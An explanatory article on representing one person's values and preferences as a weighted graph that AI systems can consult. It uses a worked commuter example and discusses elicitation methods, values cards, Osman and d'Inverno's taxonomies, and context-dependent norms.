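# Modelling one person's values and preferences as a weighted graph that an AI system can use in decisions

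## What a personal value model contains

A personal value model is a stored graph of one person's values, preferences and relevant circumstances. Software can use it to evaluate options on that person's behalf. For example, an AI system that plans journeys or compares job offers can consult the model instead of guessing what its user wants.

The parts are easiest to see in a small example. A commuter can go to work by bicycle, train or car, and cares about health, punctuality, saving money and low emissions.

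| Value | Importance weight | Bicycle | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.32 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Punctuality | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Money saved | 0.16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low emissions | 0.12 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.76** | **0.576** | **0.40** |

The importance weights show how much each value matters to the commuter relative to the others, and they add up to 1. They come from asking the commuter, a process called elicitation. The impact weights under each vehicle show how well it serves each value, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. The bottom row combines the two kinds of weight, and the bicycle scores highest.

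### Values, preferences, norms and goals

A value is something a person treats as important across many choices and uses to judge options. This definition is close to that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory much of the AI work borrows. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. The theory arranges ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values tend to conflict, as when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others. His later summary, *Understanding values* (2022), adds that a value influences action when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person. The commuter may care a great deal about honesty, but no way of getting to work is more honest than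 another, so this calculation can leave honesty out.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Liking the bicycle better than the train is a preference, whereas health is a value. The encyclopedia also separates partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account. The commuter ranks car above train above bicycle on punctuality alone, and in the reverse order on each of the other three values. A personal value model builds the total ranking from the partial ones. Some philosophers deny that this is possible in general and hold that people construct total preferences when asked. If they are right, stored weights partly reflect how the questions were asked.

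Evidence about a person's preferences can be stated or revealed. A stated preference is one the person gives in answer to a question, including a question about a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person does. For example, if a commuter says she prefers cycling but drives every day, her stated preference is for cycling and her revealed preference is for driving.

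*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a norm as a rule that permits, requires or prohibits an action in a given situation, often with a sanction for breaking it. In the paper's example, norms allow a traveller to go by train or by plane. The two differ in time and money, so the traveller's values have to settle the choice. For the commuter, a law against cycling on the motorway is a norm that rules out a route whatever weight the commuter gives to health.

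A goal is a target that a person either reaches or misses. Early AI research relied on goals, and Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, explain why that was too crude for many uses. Someone who doesn't know what is available will ask for something impossible and get nothing, or ask for too little and miss a better option. For example, there may be no journey that arrives by nine for under four euros, or there may be three, and the goal gives no way to choose between them. The line between goals and values is blurry, since Schwartz defines values as goals of a kind. To help distinguish them, Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, quote the psychologist Kurt Lewin's remark that a person does not try to "reach" fairness, but fairness guides what the person does. Health and punctuality can also guide a person's actions without ever being completed.

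### The graph and its two kinds of weight

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. A weight is a number attached to an edge or a node. One way to draw the commuter's model is with twelve arrows, one from each vehicle to each value, labelled with the impact weights. Four more arrows, labelled with the importance weights, run from the values to a node for the overall evaluation. Heavy rain would be a contextual condition, a fact about the situation that changes an impact weight, an importance weight or a ranking.

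*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) uses a different layout, in which arrows run from general values to more specific ones and each node has an importance number. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. In the paper's example, drawn from an app through which neighbours help one another, fairness sits at the top and "balanced give and take" below it. At the bottom is a property that software can check, such as whether a member asks for help no more often than they offer it. This last step, called grounding, ties the name of a value to a testable property or measurement in one setting. For the commuter's punctuality, the grounding could be the share of trips that arrive by nine.

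The most common confusion in these models is between impact weights and importance weights. An impact weight measures how much an option serves a value, while an importance weight measures how much the person cares about that value. Once the grounding is fixed, two people with very different importance weights can agree that the car is the most punctual choice. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act in a physical environment, instructs the evaluator to judge how much a course of action adds to each value from what happens, ignoring the agent's private weights, which are applied afterwards. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also treat the two parts as separate things to learn, with one shared meaning for each value and one set of weights for each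 agent. One of their simulated tests involves choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

The basic score multiplies the two numbers for each value and adds up the results:

score(option) = Σ over values of [importance(value) × impact(option, value)]

For the bicycle this gives 0.32 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.76. The train gets 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.096 = 0.576. The car scores only on punctuality, for a total of 0.40. A rule that turns weights into one overall evaluation of each option is called an aggregation, and the weighted sum is a standard choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it and notes that this follows other work in the field. The sum is justified only if the values contribute independently of one another, which is an assumption about the person.

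Storing a value's weight separately from an option's impact on that value makes it possible to update the right number when something changes. If the commuter starts a job where lateness can get them fired, the weight on punctuality might rise to 0.80 and the other three weights shrink to a third of their size. The car would then score 0.80, the train 0.592 and the bicycle 0.52, with all the impacts unchanged. If the commuter instead keeps the old job and the city builds a cycle lane, the bicycle's impact on punctuality might rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Its score would then be 0.88, with the weights unchanged. If a system had stored only the product of weight and impact, 0.16 for bicycle and punctuality, it could not determine which of the two to correct.

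A third number, relevance, can also be mistaken for an impact weight. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) multiply a person's score on each of 19 values by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the user's question raises that value. The multiplier can identify punctuality as relevant to a question about commuting, but it doesn't show whether the car or the bicycle serves punctuality better.

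### What the numbers can bear

Numbers on an ordinal scale show only a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any other set of numbers that preserves the ranking would do just as well. Cardinal scales include interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, where differences are also meaningful, and ratio scales, such as metres, where both differences and ratios are meaningful.

The weighted sum needs impacts that are at least interval measurements, because rankings alone aren't enough to compute the score. In the commuter's case, suppose the punctuality impacts of car, train and bicycle change from 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The ranking on every value stays the same, but the train now scores 0.696 and the bicycle 0.64, so the winner changes. When only rankings are known, conditional preference networks (CP-nets) are an alternative. These graphs store rankings that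 depend on other variables ("if it rains, train over bicycle") and use no numbers.

With good interval measurements, the gaps between scores can be compared. The bicycle leads the train by 0.184, about the same as the train's lead of 0.176 over the car. Even then, ratios between scores are not meaningful, because the zero point is a convention. The bicycle's 0.76 does not make it almost twice as good as the car's 0.40.

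### Where the idea comes from

The numerical part grew out of economics. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought numbers back by deriving strengths of preference from choices between lotteries. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not go that far. The commuter's table takes its weighting of separate aspects from decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by breaking them into parts. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out the conditions under which the parts can be added.

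The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the logical study of preferences to the philosophers Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963. Von Wright distinguished preferences that rest on reasons from those that only express a taste, and later logicians built models with one layer for the ranking and another for the reasons behind it. A personal value model has the same two layers, with values as the reasons.

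AI researchers needed a compact way to represent preferences because an online shop, for example, cannot ask a customer to rank hundreds of cameras. They looked for regularities that would let a few answers replace a full ranking. Brafman and Domshlak treat the sum of separate functions, one per attribute, as the best-known compact form. Meanwhile, psychologists had been listing and measuring people's values. *Psychology and Value* traces this work from Vernon and Allport through Rokeach to Schwartz.

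Research on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, brought these strands together. Osman and d'Inverno wrote in 2023 that no foundational computational model of human values existed. That is fair for values as psychologists understand them, with levels of abstraction and meanings that change with the setting, although the arithmetic was already decades old.

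### Why write the model down

Poole and Jahanbakhsh offer some evidence that a personal value model improves on the plausible guesses a language model can already make about what someone wants. They took the survey answers of 152 people, had a language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) respond to dilemmas on their behalf, and compared the order of values expressed in each response with the person's own order. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.131 when the model had no information about the person and 0.133 when it had their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. It rose to 0.292 with the full value profile in the prompt, and to 0.372 when the prompt contained only the values relevant to the question and a note on which ones to play down. Also training the model on individual values raised it to 0.522.

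The result about demographics is the most informative, since a system falls back on group membership when it has nothing better. It is somewhat weakened because the researchers picked the 152 people to be as different from one another as possible, which probably makes guessing harder than with ordinary users, and because another language model did the main scoring. When human readers rated a sample, the responses generated with selected values expressed those values only 0.19 points more strongly on a six-point scale.

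The gap between the full profile and the selected values also suggests that having the information is not enough. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring values from a few survey answers, is motivated by the same concern that putting context about a user into a prompt does not guarantee that the model acts on it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to bare preference orderings because they lump values together with impulse, addiction and social pressure. An ordering that puts career before family doesn't show whether the cause is ambition or a domineering boss. The paper also objects to plain text, which doesn't settle what counts as a value or how values relate to each other. The commuter's graph does somewhat better than either. It shows that the bicycle comes out ahead mostly because of health, and the commuter can dispute the number for health. But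 it has no place to record why health matters, for example to keep up with the children, and Edelman and colleagues would want that included too.

*Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired AI (Why, What, and How)* (2023) argues for graphs in particular because people can give the terms in a graph one agreed meaning, update them and check the reasoning done with them. A graph does not have these properties automatically. *How to store human values on a computer*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed linking each value to whatever fulfils or violates it. A commenter replied that this amounted to telling the computer to do good things and avoid bad ones, which is true of any graph whose nodes are only words.

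### What a model of one person should achieve

*Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (Sotala, 2015) lists eight requirements for a model of one person's values. It focuses on one person because, in Sotala's view, we should understand an individual's values before trying to combine those of many people.

1. It should be useful for AI safety engineering. An AI should be able to check whether its picture of someone's values is correct, and engineers should be able to judge whether a design would further those values. Sotala regards the other seven as arguably special cases of this one.
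2. It should be psychologically realistic, and so make no predictions about behaviour that are known to be false. People do not have the consistent utility functions of textbook theory.
3. It should be testable, with predictions specific enough to fail.
4. It should be functional, in that it explains how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate an agent that has them.
5. It should fit with existing theories in psychology, neuroscience, economics and related fields.
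6. It should handle internal conflict and desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it.
7. It should allow values to change, and ideally predict how they would change, so that an AI could warn someone about a choice they will later regret.
8. It should extend existing values to new cases. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane the courts had to work out what ownership was for before they could decide how high it went.

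Sotala applied the list to a proposal by Sezener, also from 2015, which treats a person's values as a hidden reward function and infers that function from the person's actions. Sotala judged that the proposal would be reasonably useful if correct, but that it was too general to test, did not allow for internal conflict, and assumed that the reward function never changes.

The commuter's weighted sum is easy to test because it predicts that the commuter will choose the bicycle. It can represent a conflict between health and punctuality, but not the conflict of a driver who wishes they didn't enjoy driving. Its weights change only when somebody revises them. Adding a new option, such as an electric scooter, requires four impact weights but no new information about the commuter. The weighted sum cannot handle a problem like the landowner's, where the meaning of the value itself is in question.

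## Naming a person's values and giving them testable meanings

The commuter's model started with four values already chosen. In a real system, someone has to find those values and then tie each one to something software can check. A mistake at either step affects every later weight.

### Starting from a list

A designer can take the values from a list that psychologists have already tested. The best known is Schwartz's list of ten values, which researchers often measure with his Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks it important to live in safe surroundings. Respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. One widely used version has 40 portraits. Researchers average the ratings for each value and usually subtract the respondent's average over all the portraits, because some people give high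 ratings to everything. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rated values by name, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance.

A list takes little effort to use, and it produces a score even for values the person would not have thought to mention. But ten broad values give little guidance on a particular choice. Schwartz's scheme puts low emissions under universalism, along with equality and social justice, so a commuter with a high universalism score may care deeply about poverty and not at all about exhaust fumes. The list also has no obvious place for punctuality.

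Osman and d'Inverno ran into the same problem in their fieldwork. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital began with the four standard values of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) and added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life during discussion. Firefighters in Costa Rica had quite different values from firefighters in Catalonia. Osman and d'Inverno therefore leave the choice of values open.

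### Asking the person

An open interview can find values that no list contains, provided the person understands the question. Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, found that many people don't understand it. They built a spoken dialogue that asks visually impaired travellers about their journeys and stores the answers as a Semantic User Model. The model is a tree that breaks each activity down into parts or ways of doing it. It also links activities to the values they promote or demote and records where the traveller needs help.

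In the first study, seven travellers could name any value they liked while an experimenter typed in what they said. Many couldn't work out what the agent meant by "value". Some reversed the relation between activity and value. For instance, they named a friend's presence as a value that swimming promotes, when they probably meant that a friend's presence makes swimming better. Others named something bad, such as fear, which created a double negative.

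In the second study, the researchers offered eight travellers a list of seven values: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth. They based the list on the first group's answers and earlier research on visually impaired travellers. They left out "information access" because travellers typically want information for the sake of time or safety. Answers that weren't on the list were usually synonyms of values that were. Some travellers were still puzzled by the idea of a value.

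Berka and colleagues sort the misunderstandings into four levels:

1. The traveller misunderstands the overall structure, for example by losing track of which activity a question concerns.
2. The traveller misunderstands a concept, such as "value" or the difference between a way of doing something and a part of it.
3. The traveller doesn't know how to answer, for example that "no value" is an acceptable reply.
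4. The system misunderstands the traveller. The speech recogniser turned "on foot" into "on food", and "health" into "house" three times in a row.

The fourth level appeared only in the second study, where speech recognition replaced the typist. Confusion at one level tended to cause confusion further down, and in several cases it put false information in the stored model. The agent read its answers back for confirmation, but some travellers confirmed wrong ones because they missed the mistake or didn't bother to correct it. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

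The average usability score rose from 38 out of 100 in the first study to 60 in the second. The rise can't be attributed to the list alone, because the second study also added a tutorial, simplified the tree and switched from Czech to English. Still, building a list from open interviews and letting people choose from it seems a sensible compromise, as long as they can add their own entries.

### Values cards

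A language model can help people put their values into words. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion.

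The researchers follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs one that is open and allows for intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a means.

The interviewer asks what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. If that doesn't work, it asks for a story from the person's own life, or about someone they admire. It then drops the criteria that are only means to an end and writes the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which the person can edit. In the researchers' illustration, three people who value honesty get different cards: one about the limits of the speaker's evidence, one about how a listener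 might misread the words, and one about whether the words feel true to the speaker. A questionnaire that asked about honesty would give all three people the same score.

Ninety-seven percent of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same project, reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

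The second half of the method combines the cards into a "moral graph". After removing duplicates, the researchers had 85 values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who move from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the people in them had become wiser. The researchers added an arrow to the graph wherever a majority agreed for a given context, for a total of 100 arrows. In the parenting case, for example, participants thought it wiser to spark a child's curiosity than simply to impose discipline.

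The card is useful for a personal value model because it describes what one person attends to and has that person's approval. The arrows describe a population, so a parent who believes in discipline would find the majority's view in the graph instead of their own. A designer could build a personal version from one person's judgements, but each person judged only three stories, which is far too few, and "wiser than" is not an importance weight. The votes are also a problem because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could sway people.

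It is less clear how well a card applies beyond the conversation that produced it. When participants chose values that would be wise in their scenario, they selected cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). The researchers think this suggests the cards generalise. It could also mean that the cards are broad enough to suit almost any scenario, especially since the software had already selected cards similar to the participant's own value.

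### From a name to a test

A card is more specific than a single word, but a person or a language model still has to judge whether an option fits it. In Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomy, the arrows end in conditions that ordinary software can check. Property nodes hold these conditions, while label nodes hold only a name, such as "fairness". A node can have more than one parent, so the taxonomy is not a simple tree. For example, "equal treatment" comes under both "social justice" and "equality".

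Property nodes may only be leaves, with no nodes below them, because a concrete test can't be more general than an abstract idea. The rule also avoids having to decide whether a test deep in the graph should count for less than one near the top.

The neighbours' help app in their example is called uHelp, and its taxonomy for fairness looks roughly like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity, understood as balanced give and take
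    - Test 1: compares a member's requests with their offers of help
    - Test 2: compares a member's requests with the times others chose them to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - Test 3: checks that tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers
    - Fitting reward (no test yet)

The two main branches come from two communities. Single parents in Barcelona wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help without ever offering it. A group supporting older people found that rule unsuitable, because its older members were supposed to ask freely without volunteering. For this group, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both meanings, and each community decides how important each one is.

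Individuals can have taxonomies of values too. Osman and d'Inverno use separate notation for the values a person holds and the values someone else believes that person holds. An assistant's model of its user represents the assistant's beliefs about the user's values, so it can be wrong even if the user knows exactly what they value.

### How a test can go wrong

Osman and d'Inverno describe the first test in words as a rule that nobody should ask for more help than they volunteer. The formula they print is:

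requests ÷ offers > 1

A member who has asked for help ten times and offered it twice has a ratio of 5 and passes, while one who has asked twice and offered ten times has a ratio of 0.2 and fails. The formula is the reverse of the description, and Test 2 has the same fault.

This is more than one misprinted sign, because the formula for how well a member satisfies Test 1 runs the same way. With R for the ratio of requests to offers, it is:

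satisfaction = (R − 1) ÷ (R_max − 1) if R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise

If the designer sets the maximum ratio at 5, the member who takes more than they give scores 1, the best possible mark, and the generous member scores −0.8.

Reversing the formula would help, but it still wouldn't measure balance. Give and take is balanced when R is about 1, where the formula gives 0, the middle of the scale. The reversed version would give its highest score to someone who offers constantly and never asks. A proper test of balance would give its highest score when R is 1 and lower scores on either side. It would also need a rule for new members who haven't offered anything, because calculating R for them would mean dividing by zero.

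The test is still labelled "balanced give and take", so a person checking their own model would probably approve it. The division of labour makes this worse, because the people concerned agree on the names while engineers write the tests. A simple safeguard is to make up a few cases with obvious answers and check whether the test gives the same answers as the person. In the commuter's model, for example, the test measures the share of trips that arrive by nine, so being a minute late counts as just as bad as being an hour late. Comparing two imaginary mornings, one with each delay, would reveal this.

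Even a test that measures what it should can have bad side effects. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp starts with Test 2 alone. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody chooses them, so the app stops them from asking for help. Test 1 fixes this by counting offers instead.

### Importance and the averaging rule

Osman and d'Inverno rate the importance of each node from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (greatest importance). Unlike the commuter's weights, these ratings don't have to add up to 1. People rarely want to rate every node, so the taxonomy needs a way to fill in the missing ratings.

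A coherence rule makes a parent's importance an aggregate of its children's. The aggregate must not depend on the order of the children, must equal the children's importance when they all have the same one, and must never fall when a child's importance rises. Together, these conditions keep the parent's importance between that of its least important child and that of its most important. The researchers use the simple average.

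Their procedure for filling in missing numbers starts at the top of the graph and works down, repeating until nothing changes:

- If a node has a number and one child lacks one, the child gets whatever number makes the average come out right.
- If several children lack numbers and nothing below them has one either, they share the remainder equally.
- If a node has no number but all its children do, it gets their average.
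- If only some of the children have numbers and nothing below the others does, the node and the remaining children all get the average of the known ones.
- If the numbers already present break the rule, the procedure reports an error and stops.

In any other case it waits for more information from elsewhere in the graph.

Adding an unimportant child wrongly lowers the parent's average. Suppose the commuter's health value has two children, exercise at 0.9 and clean air at 0.7, so health gets 0.8. The commuter then mentions posture, which matters a little, at 0.2. Health drops to 0.6, although the commuter cares about it as much as before.

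In the uHelp example, the group supporting older people gives Test 3 an importance of 0.9 and gives the other two tests 0, intending to switch those two off. Osman and d'Inverno write that the nodes above Test 3 inherit its importance. But an average over the whole taxonomy treats the zeros as real scores. Reciprocity then gets 0 and fair treatment gets 0.9, so fairness gets 0.45. For fairness to get 0.9, the software has to remove the unused branch before it averages.

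Filling in numbers downwards can produce stranger results. If the commuter gives health 0.5, exercise 0.9 and clean air 0.8, and says nothing about sleep, then sleep gets 3 × 0.5 − 1.7 = −0.2, which means mild opposition to sleep. With health at 0.2, sleep would get −1.1, which is off the scale, and the published procedure has no check to prevent this. Numbers produced this way are best used to prompt another question.

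Taking the highest child's number instead of the average would meet all three conditions, and adding an unimportant child could never lower the parent's number. However, a value with five important aspects would count no more than a value with one. The parent's number would also be less useful for estimating a missing child's number, which could be anything up to the parent's.

### Learning the person's own definition

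Another approach has the person explain examples instead of using a formula. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), Blair, Larson and Law built a dialogue system that turns one person's definition of a value into a reward model (software that scores an AI agent's behaviour). In their first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples on a small grid where it and three other agents each own an orchard.

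The system sorts more than a thousand recorded runs into groups of similar behaviour and shows the person a typical run from each group. The person explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful. A language model then proposes features that may explain the answers and suggests others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up litter. After the person responds, the system picks the run whose label is most uncertain and asks about that one too. A language model then uses the whole conversation to label new runs as respectful or not.

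Participants used 12 different features to define respect, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some features depended on the order of events, such as picking up litter before taking an apple, so a test of a single moment would miss them. Participants also ranked features or made one depend on another, which a plain average of child nodes can't represent.

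On runs the system had not seen, its labels matched the person's 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. This measure counts respectful and disrespectful runs equally, so guessing scores 50%. A small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from the same person also scored 59%, while one trained on 630 examples pooled from everyone scored 48%, no better than chance. This last result is good evidence for modelling individuals, because people meant different things by the same word and the extra examples did not make up for that.

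The results differed in the second study, where nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The dialogue system was 65% accurate and the version without reflection 53%, while networks trained on hand-coded descriptions of the accidents reached 79% for individual models and 77% for the pooled one. People agreed more in this study, and the relevant features were known in advance. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree more and the relevant features aren't known beforehand. The language models are now old, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the accuracy figures.

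It is also uncertain how much the reflection itself contributed. In the 2024 paper, the simpler version had only what people said before the reflection step, so it lacked both the reflection and the later answers about uncertain cases. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports a similar gain of 9–12% and describes a fairer comparison, in which the simpler version gets both kinds of example and lacks only the reflective dialogue.

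Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed or sharpened their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit. Edelman and colleagues worry more generally that, after a long conversation, it is hard to separate what users would have said on their own from what a model suggested and they accepted. A stored value should therefore record which parts the person volunteered.

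### What a fuller node would contain

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues argue for "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains the form of a sentence but not its content. They describe four kinds of restriction, and each would set a different requirement for a node in a personal value model.

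The first concerns what a value is about. In one version, a node must name part of living well, which rules out mere means such as acquiring wealth. This would exclude the commuter's "money saved" and "wealth" on the travellers' list. That seems too strict for a working model, because the commuter does choose partly on price, and a model without price would give bad advice. It would be better to keep the node and record what the money is for.

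Another restriction is that the person should have arrived at the value by dealing with real situations, or should accept it as a justification for acting. A third is that the value should hold up from many points of view, as honesty tends to and a passing fad does not. The last is that a new value must improve on an old one, for instance by adding something the old one left out. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each should come first. The node for such a value would need links to the values it replaced and to the reason for the change.

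Edelman and colleagues also want a model to show how values support one another. Integrity, for example, may require both honesty and courage. An acyclic taxonomy can place honesty and courage below integrity, but it can't show that two values strengthen each other, because the arrows between them would form a loop. A personal value model would need one kind of arrow for support between values and another for links from general values to specific ones.

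The proposal is still mostly theoretical, as its supporters admit, and some of them helped invent the values card, one of their main working examples. Parts of the proposal would still be easy to adopt. Besides the name and the test, a node could hold the person's reason for caring about the value, a real choice in which it mattered, and a note on whether it is a means to something else. The reason can also help identify the right test. If a commuter values health to keep up with their children, the test should measure fitness, but if they want to avoid asthma attacks, it should measure air quality along the route.

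## Recording how circumstances change the answer

The commuter's weights describe an ordinary day. On other days the commuter, with the same values, might choose differently, and a useful model has to predict that. A circumstance that changes how an option affects a value belongs with the impact weights, and one that changes how much the value matters belongs with the importance weights.

### Snow and an important meeting

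Suppose it snows. Cycling becomes dangerous and slow, so the bicycle's impact on health falls by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, and its impact on punctuality falls by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. Its new score is:

0.32 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.384

If the snow doesn't affect the other vehicles, the train still scores 0.576 and wins.

Now suppose the roads are clear but the commuter has an important meeting at nine. The vehicles are as fast as before, but being on time matters more. The model multiplies the raw punctuality weight by four, from 0.40 to 1.6. The four weights now add up to 2.2, so the model divides each by 2.2 to bring the total back to 1. Punctuality gets a weight of 0.727, health 0.145, money 0.073 and emissions 0.055, and the car scores highest.

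| | Ordinary day | Snow | Important meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | **0.76** | 0.384 | 0.564 |
| Train | 0.576 | **0.576** | 0.589 |
| Car | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.727** |

The first two columns use the same importance weights, so comparing them shows that snow lowers the bicycle's score by 0.376. Neither column can be meaningfully compared with the last one. The car's score rises from 0.40 to 0.727 there, although the car is no better. The bicycle's score falls to 0.564, but would have risen to 1.24 without the rescaling. Scores in the last column can only be compared with each other, and their ranking is the same with or without rescaling.

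The two kinds of condition also differ when the model gains a new option. If the commuter buys an electric scooter, the meeting condition applies to it immediately, but the snow condition needs new numbers for the scooter.

A remark such as "I don't cycle when it snows" doesn't show whether snow changes how well cycling serves a value or how important that value is. The system can find out by asking about one value at a time, for example whether cycling in snow is worse for the commuter's health. Some conditions do both. A bad cold might make cycling less healthy and health more important. Conditions can also change a ranking directly, without numbers, as in CP-nets and their extension, SEP-nets. A lasting change in what the person cares about calls for new stored weights instead of a condition.

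### Contextual factors and the rules they produce

*What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) gives a simple format for conditions like snow. It is meant for software that supports people in daily life, for instance by reminding them what to take along. Each "contextual factor" has four parts: a situation, an action, a value, and a number to add to the action's impact on that value when the situation holds.

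In one example, John has back problems, so his software gives taking an umbrella an impact of −1 on health and discourages him from carrying one. One day he gets caught in the rain without it and catches a cold. The missing factor is (rain, taking the umbrella, health, +3). When it rains, the impact becomes −1 + 3 = 2, so the software should tell him to take the umbrella.

From these numbers the system derives norms for each part of a larger activity, such as taking sunglasses as part of getting ready to drive:

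1. If the activity is impossible without the part, the part is always an obligation. Nobody can drive without finding the car keys.
2. For any other part, the system adds up the impacts on all values, ignoring special circumstances. A positive sum gives an obligation, zero a permission and a negative sum a prohibition.
3. The system repeats the sum for each circumstance on its own. It stores a new norm only if the sign changes.
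4. It does the same for pairs of circumstances and then for larger combinations.

Suppose that taking sunglasses has an impact of 1 on safety and −1 on punctuality, that bright sun adds 3 to the safety impact, and that running late subtracts 2 from the punctuality impact. Without either circumstance, the impacts sum to 0, so the driver may take the sunglasses. In bright sun the sum is 3, so the driver should take them. When the driver is late the sum is −2, so they should leave them. When the driver is late in bright sun the sum is 1, so they should take them. Tielman and colleagues derive the same four norms for sunglasses.

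When two norms disagree, the system follows the more specific one. It can therefore store both "don't take an umbrella" and "take an umbrella when it rains" without ever having to establish that it isn't raining. The drawback is that the system treats unknown weather like dry weather, so John leaves the umbrella at home if the forecast fails to load.

The formula in the 2018 paper mistakenly adds the context number to the action's impact on every value, although each contextual factor applies to only one. In the paper's example, snow makes cycling less healthy but no less sustainable. If cycling has an impact of 2 on each value and snow lowers its impact on health by 3, the correct sum is (2 − 3) + 2 = 1, which makes cycling an obligation. The printed formula gives (2 − 3) + (2 − 3) = −2, which prohibits it.

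*Deriving norms from actions, values, and context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019), a later summary, describes the intended sum in words as the action's value numbers plus those of the context. It also adds a rule for alternatives. The sign of the sum can't settle the commuter's choice, because all three vehicles have positive scores and would all be obligatory. Under the new rule, the alternative with the highest score is obligatory and the rest are prohibited. If several tie for the highest score, those are permitted instead of obligatory. For the commuter, this gives "cycle" and "take the train when it snows".

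Derived norms update automatically when a number changes, but they don't record how much better one option is than another. In snow the train leads the bicycle by 0.192, and the norm would be the same if it led by 0.001. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that ignoring one norm may make a driver a minute late, while ignoring another means not arriving at all. A system that gives advice should keep the scores and use the norms to explain them.

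Tielman and colleagues also point out that adding up the effects of several circumstances assumes they are independent. Snow and darkness together may be much worse for a cyclist than the sum of the two. Addition can also give results outside a fixed scale. If the bicycle's health impact starts at 1, and snow takes away 0.8 and darkness 0.4, the result is −0.2, which is below the worst possible score. Ten circumstances, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, so a designer could keep addition as the default and ask the person only about combinations that are common or dangerous.

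### A separate set of importance weights for each context

The framework leaves out how much each value matters to the person, although its designers note that a weighted sum could include it. It therefore cannot represent the effect of the commuter's meeting, but Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies can. Each context gets its own copy of the taxonomy, with the same nodes and arrows but new importance numbers, and a zero switches a node off. If a context needs a node that doesn't exist yet, the designer first adds it to the general taxonomy, so that all contexts share one vocabulary.

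A context is a set of testable properties, and it holds when all of them are true. For example, "important meeting" might require a calendar entry before ten o'clock and a guest from outside the company. The suggested procedure sets the importance of the concrete tests first and then works up to the abstract values, on the assumption that people can judge a specific test in a specific situation more easily than an abstract value. Osman and d'Inverno do not specify where the importance numbers come from.

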